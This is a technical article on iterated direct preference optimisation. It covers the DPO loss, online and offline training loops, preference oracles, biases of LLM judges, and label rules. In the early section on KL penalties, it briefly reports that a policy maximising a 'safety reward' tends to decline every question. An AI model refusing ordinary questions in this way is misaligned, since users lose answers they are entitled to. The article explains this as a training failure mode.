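# Iterated direct preference optimisation and the sampling of preference labels from a preference oracle

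## Direct preference optimisation and the repeated training loop

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The original form of DPO uses a fixed dataset of comparisons. Iterated DPO gathers new comparisons as training proceeds. The current model writes the responses, the judge compares them, and training on these comparisons updates the model, which then writes the next batch.

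The judge can be a person, a reward model (a separate network that gives each response a score) or another language model instructed to pick the better response. Researchers call any such judge a preference oracle. The recorded outcome of one comparison is a label.

Researchers call the language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the model generates a response a one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response, π(a|x), is the product of its token probabilities. The policy π is the whole distribution over responses. The starting policy, π_0, is usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers, and π_t is the policy after t rounds of the loop.

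### From a reward to a loss

Suppose each response has a reward r(x, a), a number for how good it is. Maximising the average reward alone has an unwelcome solution, which is to give the single highest-scoring response every time. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a "safety reward": a policy that maximises it tends to decline every question. A learned reward is also reliable only for text like the text it was fitted to, so a policy that wanders far enough can score well with bad answers. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally π_0:

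maximise E[r(x, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and responses from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

This problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on training from human feedback, writes out every line of the algebra, and the argument is short. Put the penalty inside the average and divide by −β. For a given prompt, the task is now to minimise the average over π of

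log [ π(a|x) / (π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β)) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that and leaves behind only a term −log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore the rescaled denominator:

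π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal probabilities come from multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaling. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the optimal probabilities are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. At β = 0.5 they are about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. At β = 0.1 the third response has a probability above 0.999, so the same rewards can give a varied or a nearly deterministic policy depending on β.

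For a real model nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. Engineers had therefore approached the optimum indirectly, by fitting a reward model to the comparisons and then running reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

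r(x, a) = β log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Any policy has one, even if nobody trained a reward model. In the example at β = 1, the implicit rewards of the three responses are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original rewards 0, 1 and 2, each minus the constant log Z(x).

The constant drops out as soon as one compares two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that the oracle prefers a to b is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward matters, so Z(x) cancels. Write a⁺ for the preferred response and a⁻ for the other. The DPO loss for one labelled pair is the negative log-probability of the observed label:

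L = −log σ( β log(π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)) − β log(π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)) )

Training minimises the average of L over the dataset. This is ordinary binary classification with the language model used as the reward model, and it needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to two known texts.

When training starts from the reference, both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance of the correct label is one half, and L is log 2, or about 0.69. Each step then raises the log-probability of a⁺ and lowers that of a⁻. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is large when the implicit reward ranks the wrong response higher, and shrinks once it ranks the right one well ahead. They also found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

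However, the loss constrains only the gap between the two responses. Lambert warns that the probability of the preferred response can fall during training, provided the rejected one falls faster. Suppose both start at 0.3, and the preferred response ends at 0.2 and the rejected one at 0.05. The gap has widened and the loss has fallen, but 0.35 of the probability has moved to responses outside the pair, and no label indicates whether those are any good.

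### Why one fixed dataset is not enough

In the original recipe, engineers sample pairs of responses from π_ref, collect preference labels once and train. Often they skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) distinguishes two resulting mismatches between the dataset and the model being trained. An initial shift exists if another model wrote the responses, and a gradual shift develops as training moves π_t away from π_0. Rafailov and colleagues reduce the initial shift by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, but this doesn't address the gradual shift, which any successful training will produce.

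These shifts are large. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement from Anthropic's early work on Claude in which the trained policy gave its responses, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times the probability that the starting policy gave them. Because token probabilities multiply, an increase of about 10% per token is enough to produce this ratio over 250 tokens. The trained model therefore writes texts that the starting model would almost never have produced, and that a dataset from the starting model almost never contains. Dong and colleagues also measured the distance between two models from one family, Google's Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, on 15,000 prompts, and found an average KL divergence of 456.4. The responses in a dataset borrowed from a sibling model can therefore differ greatly from those of the model being trained, even before training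 begins.

Comparisons among mediocre responses provide little information about how to rank good ones. As the policy improves, it writes responses of a quality that is rare in the dataset, so their implicit rewards are extrapolations. Xiong and colleagues say informally that DPO would need an infinite dataset covering every prompt and response to be sure of reaching π*. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case limit on accuracy for every method that uses only comparisons between the starting policy's responses, so a better loss does not remove the difficulty.

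Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a summarisation task. The model trained by offline DPO improved at first, then its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply at around 3,500 training steps. The model trained online, with fresh comparisons, kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. But the two runs also differed in the source of their labels, which came from humans in the offline run and from a large language model in the online run. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the source of labels the same and varied only how often the model wrote new responses. Offline training still performed clearly worse.

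### The loop

Kim and colleagues state the basic procedure in a form close to the following. Starting from π_0, round t goes:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. For each prompt x, sample two responses independently from the current policy π_t.
3. Query the oracle on each pair and record which response it prefers.
4. Minimise the DPO loss on the labelled pairs to obtain π_{t+1}.
5. Return to step 1 with π_{t+1} in place of π_t.

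Step 4 uses a simplified gradient. The policy's parameters affect the loss both directly and through the responses the policy generated in step 2. A complete gradient would include both effects, but Guo and colleagues leave out the second and treat the sampled pairs and their labels as fixed data. This keeps the update as simple as in offline DPO, but no update accounts for its own effect on the next round's comparisons.

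Published versions of the loop differ in whether they reuse old data. Kim and colleagues train each round on the new batch alone, while Dong and colleagues add each batch to the earlier data, so early comparisons continue to influence training.

Anyone who runs the loop still has to settle four matters: the label rule, the sampler, the reference policy and the stopping point.

The label rule turns the oracle's preference into a training target. In their analysis, Kim and colleagues sample the label, so if the oracle prefers a to b with probability 0.7, a is labelled the preferred response 70% of the time. On their chat tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues score several responses with a reward model and always label the highest-scoring one preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected, however close the scores are.

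The sampler is the distribution from which the compared responses come. Step 2 draws both responses from the current policy, whereas Xiong and colleagues draw one from the best policy found so far and the other from a second policy. The second policy can be the reference policy or one that engineers select because it differs from the first where the reward estimate is least certain.

The reference policy can stay fixed at π_0 or change between rounds. Xiong and colleagues keep it fixed, so if one reward function explains all the labels, every round has the same target policy π*. Others reset it to the previous round's policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round but not its total distance from π_0, which can grow over many rounds.

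The loss does not determine when to stop training. Lanchantin and colleagues train for a set number of steps and keep the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted score on held-out prompts. On the chat tasks, that score comes from the same reward model that labelled the training pairs, so it cannot be used to detect the reward model's mistakes. They use different judges for the final evaluation.

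In the repeated training loop, each round's output shapes the next round's input, so a poor choice of sampler or reference can affect later rounds instead of doing its damage once, as it would with a fixed dataset. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse this feedback mathematically in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They find that the policy may settle, oscillate indefinitely or collapse onto a few responses, depending on how closely the sampler and the reference follow the current policy, the size of the updates and the structure of the preferences.

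### Offline, iterated and online training

Offline, iterated and online DPO differ in how often the model that generates the responses is updated to match the model being trained. Lanchantin and colleagues use s for the number of parameter updates between synchronisations. Offline DPO never synchronises, so s is infinite. Fully online DPO has s = 1, so every update uses responses from the newest parameters. Iterated DPO lies between them. In its usual form, the model trains on a whole dataset, generates a new one and trains again, which can mean hundreds of updates per round. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried shorter intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates, which they call semi-online.

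Synchronising less often keeps the writing model the same for longer, so many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer. On mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues found no measurable loss in performance at s = 100. On chat prompts, the same interval was too unstable with their settings, but intervals of 5 and 10 worked about as well as 1. They used only 1,000 chat prompts, so 32 updates made a full pass through them. The longest safe interval evidently depends on the task and the size of the prompt set.

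Many papers use "online" loosely for any method that collects labels during training, but Kim and colleagues point out that methods working in batches are strictly only partly online. On-policy responses come from the current policy, and off-policy responses come from anything else, including an earlier version of the same model. This distinction is separate from when the labels are collected, so an engineer who sends another model's responses to the oracle halfway through training is collecting labels online for off-policy data.

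### Origins and present use

Repeated rounds of feedback predate DPO. Xiong and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2022 work and Meta's 2023 work on Llama 2 both used a reward model and reinforcement learning to retrain models about once a week on new comparisons from crowdworkers. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023 with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, others took until about autumn to find data and settings that made it work well.

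In December 2023, two groups combined DPO with repeated rounds of training. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, mainly proposed a different loss and introduced Iterative DPO as a comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human comparisons, had it write four responses to each of 20,000 further instructions, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst of each four for a second round. The win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 50.2 to 53.6 per cent, but the second round also used new instructions, so the new responses may not account for all of the gain. Xiong and colleagues arrived at a similar algorithm through a theoretical analysis of how a learner with a KL penalty should gather comparisons. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues shortened each round to a single update and used a large language model to label each pair as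 it was generated. They estimated that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps and 256,000 samples, which people could hardly have labelled fast enough.

Since then much of the attention has gone to reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a program verifies the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems as pipelines that combine such training with preference optimisation in separate stages. One example Lambert lists is Liquid AI's LFM2, from November 2025, which was trained with DPO on semi-online data and then, in a final stage, with checkable rewards. He judges that DPO leads to a "good/solid model, but not to the best model". The DPO loss may not be the reason, since Lanchantin and colleagues found that models trained with online DPO solved 58.7 per cent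 of a standard set of mathematics problems, while those trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, solved 58.1 per cent, a difference well within measurement error.

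## Defining the preference oracle and its win probabilities

In step 3 of the training loop, the preference oracle receives two responses and returns a label. The same pair can get different labels, because two people may disagree and a language model judge may give a different verdict on a second run. The usual definition therefore assigns each pair a probability that the first response is preferred, and treats the label as a random draw with that probability.

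Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, define the oracle as a function that takes a prompt x and two responses, a and b, and returns a number between 0 and 1. This number is the win probability, P(a ≻ b | x). A query to the oracle produces a label

y ~ Bernoulli(P(a ≻ b | x))

so y is 1, meaning that a is preferred, with probability P(a ≻ b | x), and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues use the same definition, as do Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, instead use the word "oracle" for the random 0-or-1 answer and define P as its average, which leads to the same mathematics. In either version a query reveals a label and not the probability behind it.

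Exactly one response wins each comparison, so the win probabilities must satisfy a symmetry condition:

P(a ≻ b | x) + P(b ≻ a | x) = 1

A response therefore has a win probability of 1/2 against a copy of itself. The definition has no separate value for a tie, so 1/2 also represents indifference.

The same function can compare whole policies. The win rate of π over π′ is the average win probability when π writes one response and π′ writes the other:

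P(π ≻ π′ | x) = E[P(a ≻ b | x)], with a drawn from π and b from π′

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats B with probability σ(0.5), or about 0.62. B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. A policy that generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a win rate of about 0.56 over a policy that picks uniformly among them. By symmetry, every policy has a win rate of 1/2 over itself, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opposing policy.

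### Preferences with and without a reward

The Bradley–Terry model is a strong assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes its use for contests between players, where each player's ability is fixed but chance affects every game. A written response does not change between readings, so the randomness in comparing two responses has to come from the judge.

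The Bradley–Terry model also constrains how the win probabilities of different pairs relate. The odds of a win are P/(1 − P), and under this model their logarithm is the difference in reward. The odds for A over C must therefore equal the odds for A over B multiplied by the odds for B over C. In the example, this gives odds of 1.65 × 1.65 = 2.72, or a probability of 0.73.

Real preferences need not be consistent with any reward. Suppose three annotators rank the responses, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB, and the system picks one annotator at random for each query. Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each of these win probabilities is 2/3. The combined preferences form a cycle, although each annotator is consistent. No reward can reproduce them, because A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would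 have to exceed A's. The best Bradley–Terry fit to a large, balanced set of these labels gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 1/2 for every pair.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the puzzle to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox. A response that beats every other with probability above 1/2 is called a Condorcet winner, and the three-annotator example has none. Because a Condorcet winner may not exist, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) looks for a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

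Chen and colleagues define two conditions that are weaker than Bradley–Terry but still rule out such cycles. Preferences are transitive if some ordering of the responses gives each one a win probability of at least 1/2 against every response below it. They are strongly transitive if P(a ≻ c) is also at least as large as both P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c) whenever a ranks above b and b above c. Each row of the table adds a requirement to the row above it, and each example fails the requirement of the next row.

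| Structure | Requirement | P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C), P(A ≻ C) | An oracle that produces these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Symmetry only | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | The three annotators in equal shares |
| Transitive | Some ordering in which higher responses win at least half the time | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 | The same annotators, with ABC chosen for 60% of queries and the others for 20% each |
| Strongly transitive | Win probabilities do not fall as the gap in rank widens | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | One judge with the fixed ranking ABC who guesses on 40% of queries |
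| Bradley–Terry | Odds multiply along the ordering | 0.62, 0.62, 0.73 | Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 |

Whether there is a cycle depends only on the annotators' shares. With a 60% share for ABC there is no cycle, but A still beats C less often than it beats B, even though C ranks below B. The judge who sometimes guesses has a clear ranking, but no set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits the answers exactly, because 0.80 for each neighbouring pair would require 0.94 for A over C.

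Lee and colleagues use a formula that allows cycles and respects symmetry. They describe each response by a vector of features φ and set P(a ≻ b | x) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)), where Θ is a skew-symmetric matrix and μ satisfies μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b), so the two win probabilities sum to 1. If the only features are the reward and a constant, φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b) can reduce to r(a) − r(b), which gives Bradley–Terry when μ = σ. If the feature vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, the formula gives the three annotators' cycle.

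### People as the oracle

When people label the pairs, the win probability is the average of each annotator's probability of choosing a. A value of 0.7 can mean that 70% of annotators always choose a and the rest never do, or that every annotator chooses a 70% of the time. Both kinds of variation exist. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites psychological and economic studies, going back to Amos Tversky's in 1969, to support the view that human judgements can be intransitive or random. Ye and colleagues add that annotators make mistakes when they lack time, attention or care, and that they may not be representative.

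Isolated labels cannot show whether annotators disagree with one another or individually waver. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons do not identify the hidden types in a mixed population, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. In the three-annotator example, the labels never form a cycle if one annotator labels all three pairs, but they form one a third of the time if the system picks an annotator at random for each pair. The win probabilities are the same in both cases, and the oracle's definition includes nothing else.

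A policy trained on a win probability of 0.7 for a can serve everyone by favouring a if the 0.7 reflects people wavering between the two responses. If it instead reflects a stable minority of 30% who prefer the other response, favouring a consistently disappoints the same people, and the labels don't distinguish this case from the first.

### Reward models and preference models

Collecting new human labels is too expensive for most repeated training, so engineers often fit a reward model to existing labels and convert its scores into win probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model fits well, the win probability estimates how often the original annotators would choose response a. It therefore reflects disagreement between annotators, noise in each annotator's choices, and the reward model's errors.

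The win probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because the constant cancels as log Z(x) did in the DPO loss, but multiplying the rewards changes the probabilities. If the rewards of A, B and C double to 2, 1 and 0, the win probabilities rise from 0.62, 0.62 and 0.73 to 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. Multiplying the original rewards by ten raises every win probability above 0.99. The ranking is the same in all three cases. A reward model fitted by maximum likelihood gets its scale from the preference labels, but after normalisation or clipping the scale no longer reflects those labels. A model trained on ratings from 1 to 5 does not get its scale from comparisons, so a one-point gap in rating does not imply that 73% of people prefer the higher-rated response. Engineers can restore a meaningful scale by choosing the multiplier whose win probabilities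 best predict a separate set of human comparisons.

Ye and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry reward models typically predict about 70% of human choices correctly, and they take this as a sign that the model may be too simple. The figure is weak evidence for that, because randomness in the labels limits the accuracy of any predictor. In the example with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, even someone who knew the exact rewards would predict only 66% of the labels correctly.

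A preference model takes both responses as input together, which avoids the assumption of a reward. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer "A" or "B" and used its probability of generating "A" as the win probability. On RewardBench, a test set of pairs with known better responses, this model scored 94.9% on reasoning tasks, against 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry reward model built from the same language model and data. The two models' scores differed by less than two percentage points on the other three categories. The test measures accuracy, not cyclic preferences, so the gain may come simply from processing the two responses together.

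Ranking eight responses takes eight scores from a reward model, but a preference model needs 28 queries to compare every pair, and the difference grows with the number of candidates. Partly for this reason, Dong and colleagues used the reward model in their own training loop.

### Judging models

When a general-purpose language model is the judge, its win probability for a is the probability of the token that names a, divided by the total probability of the two permitted answers. This number measures the model's uncertainty about its next token and may differ from the share of people who would prefer a.

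The probability a language model judge gives is often too extreme. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, which of two European political parties was more right-wing. 74% of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are right. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's calibration error on a test of general knowledge rose from 0.007 to 0.074 during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

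Some companies limit or withhold token probabilities. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic never returns them. The alternative is to query the model repeatedly and count its verdicts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used three queries per pair, which can only produce estimates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If a pair's true win probability is near 1/2, reducing the standard error to five percentage points takes about 100 queries.

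The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, affects a one-token verdict in the same way as the reward scale. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the log-odds by ten, so a win probability of 0.6 becomes 0.98. At zero temperature the model gives the same verdict every time, so the labels no longer reflect its original uncertainty.

### Answer checkers and ties

For mathematics problems with a known answer, the oracle can be a program that scores correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0. A correct response should beat an incorrect one with probability 1, while two correct or two incorrect responses tie at 1/2. The 1/2 means there are no grounds for choosing between them, not that there is disagreement. Passing the scores through σ would be a mistake, because σ(1 − 0) is 0.73, so the incorrect response would win 27% of the time.

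Other oracles also produce ties, and how ties are counted changes the win probability. Suppose annotators choose a in 30% of comparisons, choose b in 10% and call the remaining 60% equal. Counting each tie as half a win, or settling it with a coin flip, gives a win probability of 0.6. Discarding the ties gives 0.75, which makes a mild preference look much stronger. Dong and colleagues removed pairs with small score differences from their training data on the grounds that such labels tend to be noisy. This may help a reward model learn the ranking, but the remaining pairs no longer reflect how often people see little difference.

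### Removing the effect of presentation order

People and judging models have to read one response before the other, and the order can affect the result. Let q(a, b) be the judge's probability of choosing a when a comes first, and q(b, a) its probability of choosing b when b comes first. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.7. They sum to 1.6, so the symmetry condition fails. Averaging a's chances over the two orders restores it:

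P̄(a ≻ b) = ½ [q(a, b) + 1 − q(b, a)]

In this case the average is ½(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6. Exchanging a and b in the formula gives 0.4, and the two probabilities now sum to 1 whatever the judge's bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies this average to its judges. However, averaging the probabilities can understate a preference. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds removes that amount and gives 0.66 in the example instead of 0.60.

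An engineer who can make only one query per pair can choose the order at random each time. The resulting label favours a with probability exactly P̄(a ≻ b), so the labels are symmetric on average, though any single label may still depend on the order. Dong and colleagues randomised the order when they trained their preference model. This makes the model less likely to learn a preference for one position, but it does not guarantee symmetry when someone queries the model in a single order.

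If the judge returns only verdicts, a common method is to present each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points but turned 32.8% of one Claude model's comparisons into ties. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the method lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, because many of the discarded verdicts were correct. Averaging probabilities across the two orders would have kept some of that information.

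Recent measurements of position bias vary widely. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the share of verdicts for the first response differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Response order can strongly affect a judge's verdicts even when the overall figure is low, because a bias towards the first response on some questions cancels a bias towards the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant bias overall, but order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions.

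Even the direction of a judge's position bias can change between tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of the 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's 329 order-dependent verdicts favoured the second response. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second response in 794 of its 908 order-dependent verdicts on the same task, although its overall bias in *Reliability without Validity* was only 0.041. A published bias figure is therefore a poor substitute for testing the judge on the prompts and responses that the training loop will use.

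*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared six small judging models with human ratings of texts and found that position bias occurs mostly on pairs of similar quality. Iterated DPO is likely to produce many such pairs because both responses usually come from the same policy. If training makes the policy's responses more alike, the order in which they are shown to the judge will decide a growing share of the labels.

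### Cycles in judging models

Researchers often check a judge's consistency by asking it to compare every pair among three responses and counting how often the verdicts form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Such counts do not show that the win probabilities themselves contain a cycle. In the example with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, three independently drawn labels form a cycle about 21% of the time, even though a reward explains the preferences perfectly. Labels chosen by coin flip form a cycle 25% of the time. For the three annotators, whose win probabilities do contain a cycle, the rate is 33%. All the rates in *LFQA-HP-1M* are low enough that noise alone could explain them.

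Noise is also consistent with much of the other evidence. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more inconsistency when the compared models were close in quality, and more with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge than with the stronger GPT-4-Turbo. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found a correlation of 0.93 between how often judges gave intransitive verdicts and how often they changed their verdict with the order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles when averaging over the judge's probabilities than when taking the most likely verdict. Letting the judge reason before comparing a pair made its verdicts more accurate but increased the number of cycles.

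In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish noise from deeper inconsistency by changing the number of items. They prove that if items have evenly spaced Bradley–Terry rewards, the share of triples that form a cycle falls towards zero as the list grows, because most items are then far apart. When three small language models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, the share stayed roughly constant. But they varied list length by drawing random subsets from one pool of cases. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the pool, so the expected share stays constant under any preferences, including Bradley–Terry ones.

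Chawla and colleagues tested this more directly by asking seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating every comparison with different wordings and in both orders. They estimated win probabilities from the answers and checked them for strong transitivity, which holds whenever a judge compares fixed scores with independent noise added to each. The violations were larger than such noise could produce, and they remained when the wording and order were held fixed. For instance, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

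They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, chosen at random. This model often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for human respondents and 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B. On jokes, the number for Gemma 4 31B was 3.1, so a judge that behaves as though it has one reward on one task may not do so on another. These tests used short, fixed items rather than the long responses that a training loop compares, but they show that one language model can behave like the pool of three annotators. Replacing many people with a single judge therefore does not guarantee that a reward exists.

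## Turning win probabilities into training labels

The DPO loss needs a winner for each pair, but a preference oracle is often undecided. Suppose it prefers response a to response b with probability P = 0.7. An engineer who knows P, or can estimate it, has three ways to turn it into a training target:

- Draw the label at random, so that a wins with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3.
- Always mark the likelier winner, which here is a.
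- Train on the number 0.7 itself, as a soft label.

The rules give the same label when P is 0 or 1. For any other value, the choice of rule affects how far apart training is meant to push the two responses.

### The target for the reward gap

Write h for the implicit reward of a minus that of b:

h = β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))

The policy's implied prediction is that a wins with probability σ(h). The DPO loss is −log σ(h) if the label favours a and −log σ(−h) if it favours b. A drawn label favours a with probability P, so the expected loss is

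−P log σ(h) − (1 − P) log σ(−h)

The expected loss on a drawn label is the cross-entropy between P and the prediction σ(h). This is also the loss for a soft label, so both kinds of label have the same target. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) splits the cross-entropy into the KL divergence between P and σ(h), which training can reduce to zero, and the entropy of P, which training cannot change. At P = 0.7 the entropy is 0.61 and the loss starts at 0.69, so even a perfect model lowers the loss only slightly on such pairs.

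The slope of the expected loss with respect to h is σ(h) − P. Training raises h while the prediction is below P and lowers it while the prediction is above P. With enough labels, it settles at

h = log(P/(1 − P))

For P = 0.7 the target gap is 0.85. Dividing this by β gives the required shift in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities. At β = 0.1 the shift is 8.5, which multiplies the odds of writing a rather than b by about 4,800. The label rule has reproduced P exactly, so it is the small β that turns a mild preference into a nearly certain choice.

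If the engineer always marks the likelier winner, the loss is −log σ(h), as though P were 1. This loss keeps falling as h grows, so the target gap is infinite whether the preference is 51% or 99%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when P = 1 the optimal policy gives b zero probability for every β, so the KL penalty has no effect. The problem starts before P reaches 1, because log-odds rise steeply near certainty. An increase in P from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the target gap as an increase from 0.5 to 0.91.

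### One label per pair

The finite target for drawn labels assumes many draws for the same pair. In a typical dataset, each pair of long responses appears once and has one label, so a has won either all or none of its recorded comparisons with b. A model that could set the probability of every response separately would send the gap to plus infinity or, in 30% of cases, to minus infinity. A few repeats don't solve the problem, because at P = 0.8 three labels all agree about half the time.

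Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible responses and one label per pair, where A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO moved all the probability to A at every β they tried. They also found that DPO gives zero probability to a response that never wins in the data, regardless of β. They expect this to happen often in real datasets, where most responses appear too rarely to have a recorded win.

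Real language models share parameters across responses, which limits the gap. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, each with one clear and one rambling response, and the oracle prefers the clear one with probability 0.7. A model that can adjust only its general tendency to write clearly has to fit all 1,000 labels with a single gap. About 700 labels favour the clear response, so the best gap is again about 0.85. If the model can instead memorise each prompt, it can fit every label perfectly by making all 1,000 gaps infinite, including about 300 that favour the rambling response.

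Large models can memorise in this way. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a dialogue dataset with coin flips and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on them for three passes. The correct gap was zero for every pair, but DPO brought the training loss close to zero, while the loss on held-out pairs with their original labels rose. A reward model built from the same language model did no better than guessing on the random labels. Their ordinary DPO runs used a tenth of the learning rate and made only one pass, so models probably memorise much less in ordinary training.

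Stopping early helps for the same reason. In a single pass over fresh pairs, training updates the model once on each label, and the average update over the random labels is the same as with soft labels. Iterated DPO benefits from this because every round supplies new pairs, though repeated passes over one round's batch can undo the benefit.

Shared parameters help less if the engineer always marks the likelier winner. All 1,000 labels in the example would then favour the clear response, and the target gap would be infinite even for the model with one adjustable number. Stopping early still limits the gap, because the updates shrink as it widens, so it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the gap's final size then depends on the learning rate and the length of training rather than on P.

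Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the older approach, with a separate reward model, suffered less from this problem because engineers regularise reward models, which keeps the fitted rewards finite even when every label is 0 or 1. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### Finite targets from label smoothing and IPO

Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant. If the engineer always marks the more likely winner, the target gap becomes log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 at ε = 0.1. This gap is finite but the same for a near-tie as for a clear win.

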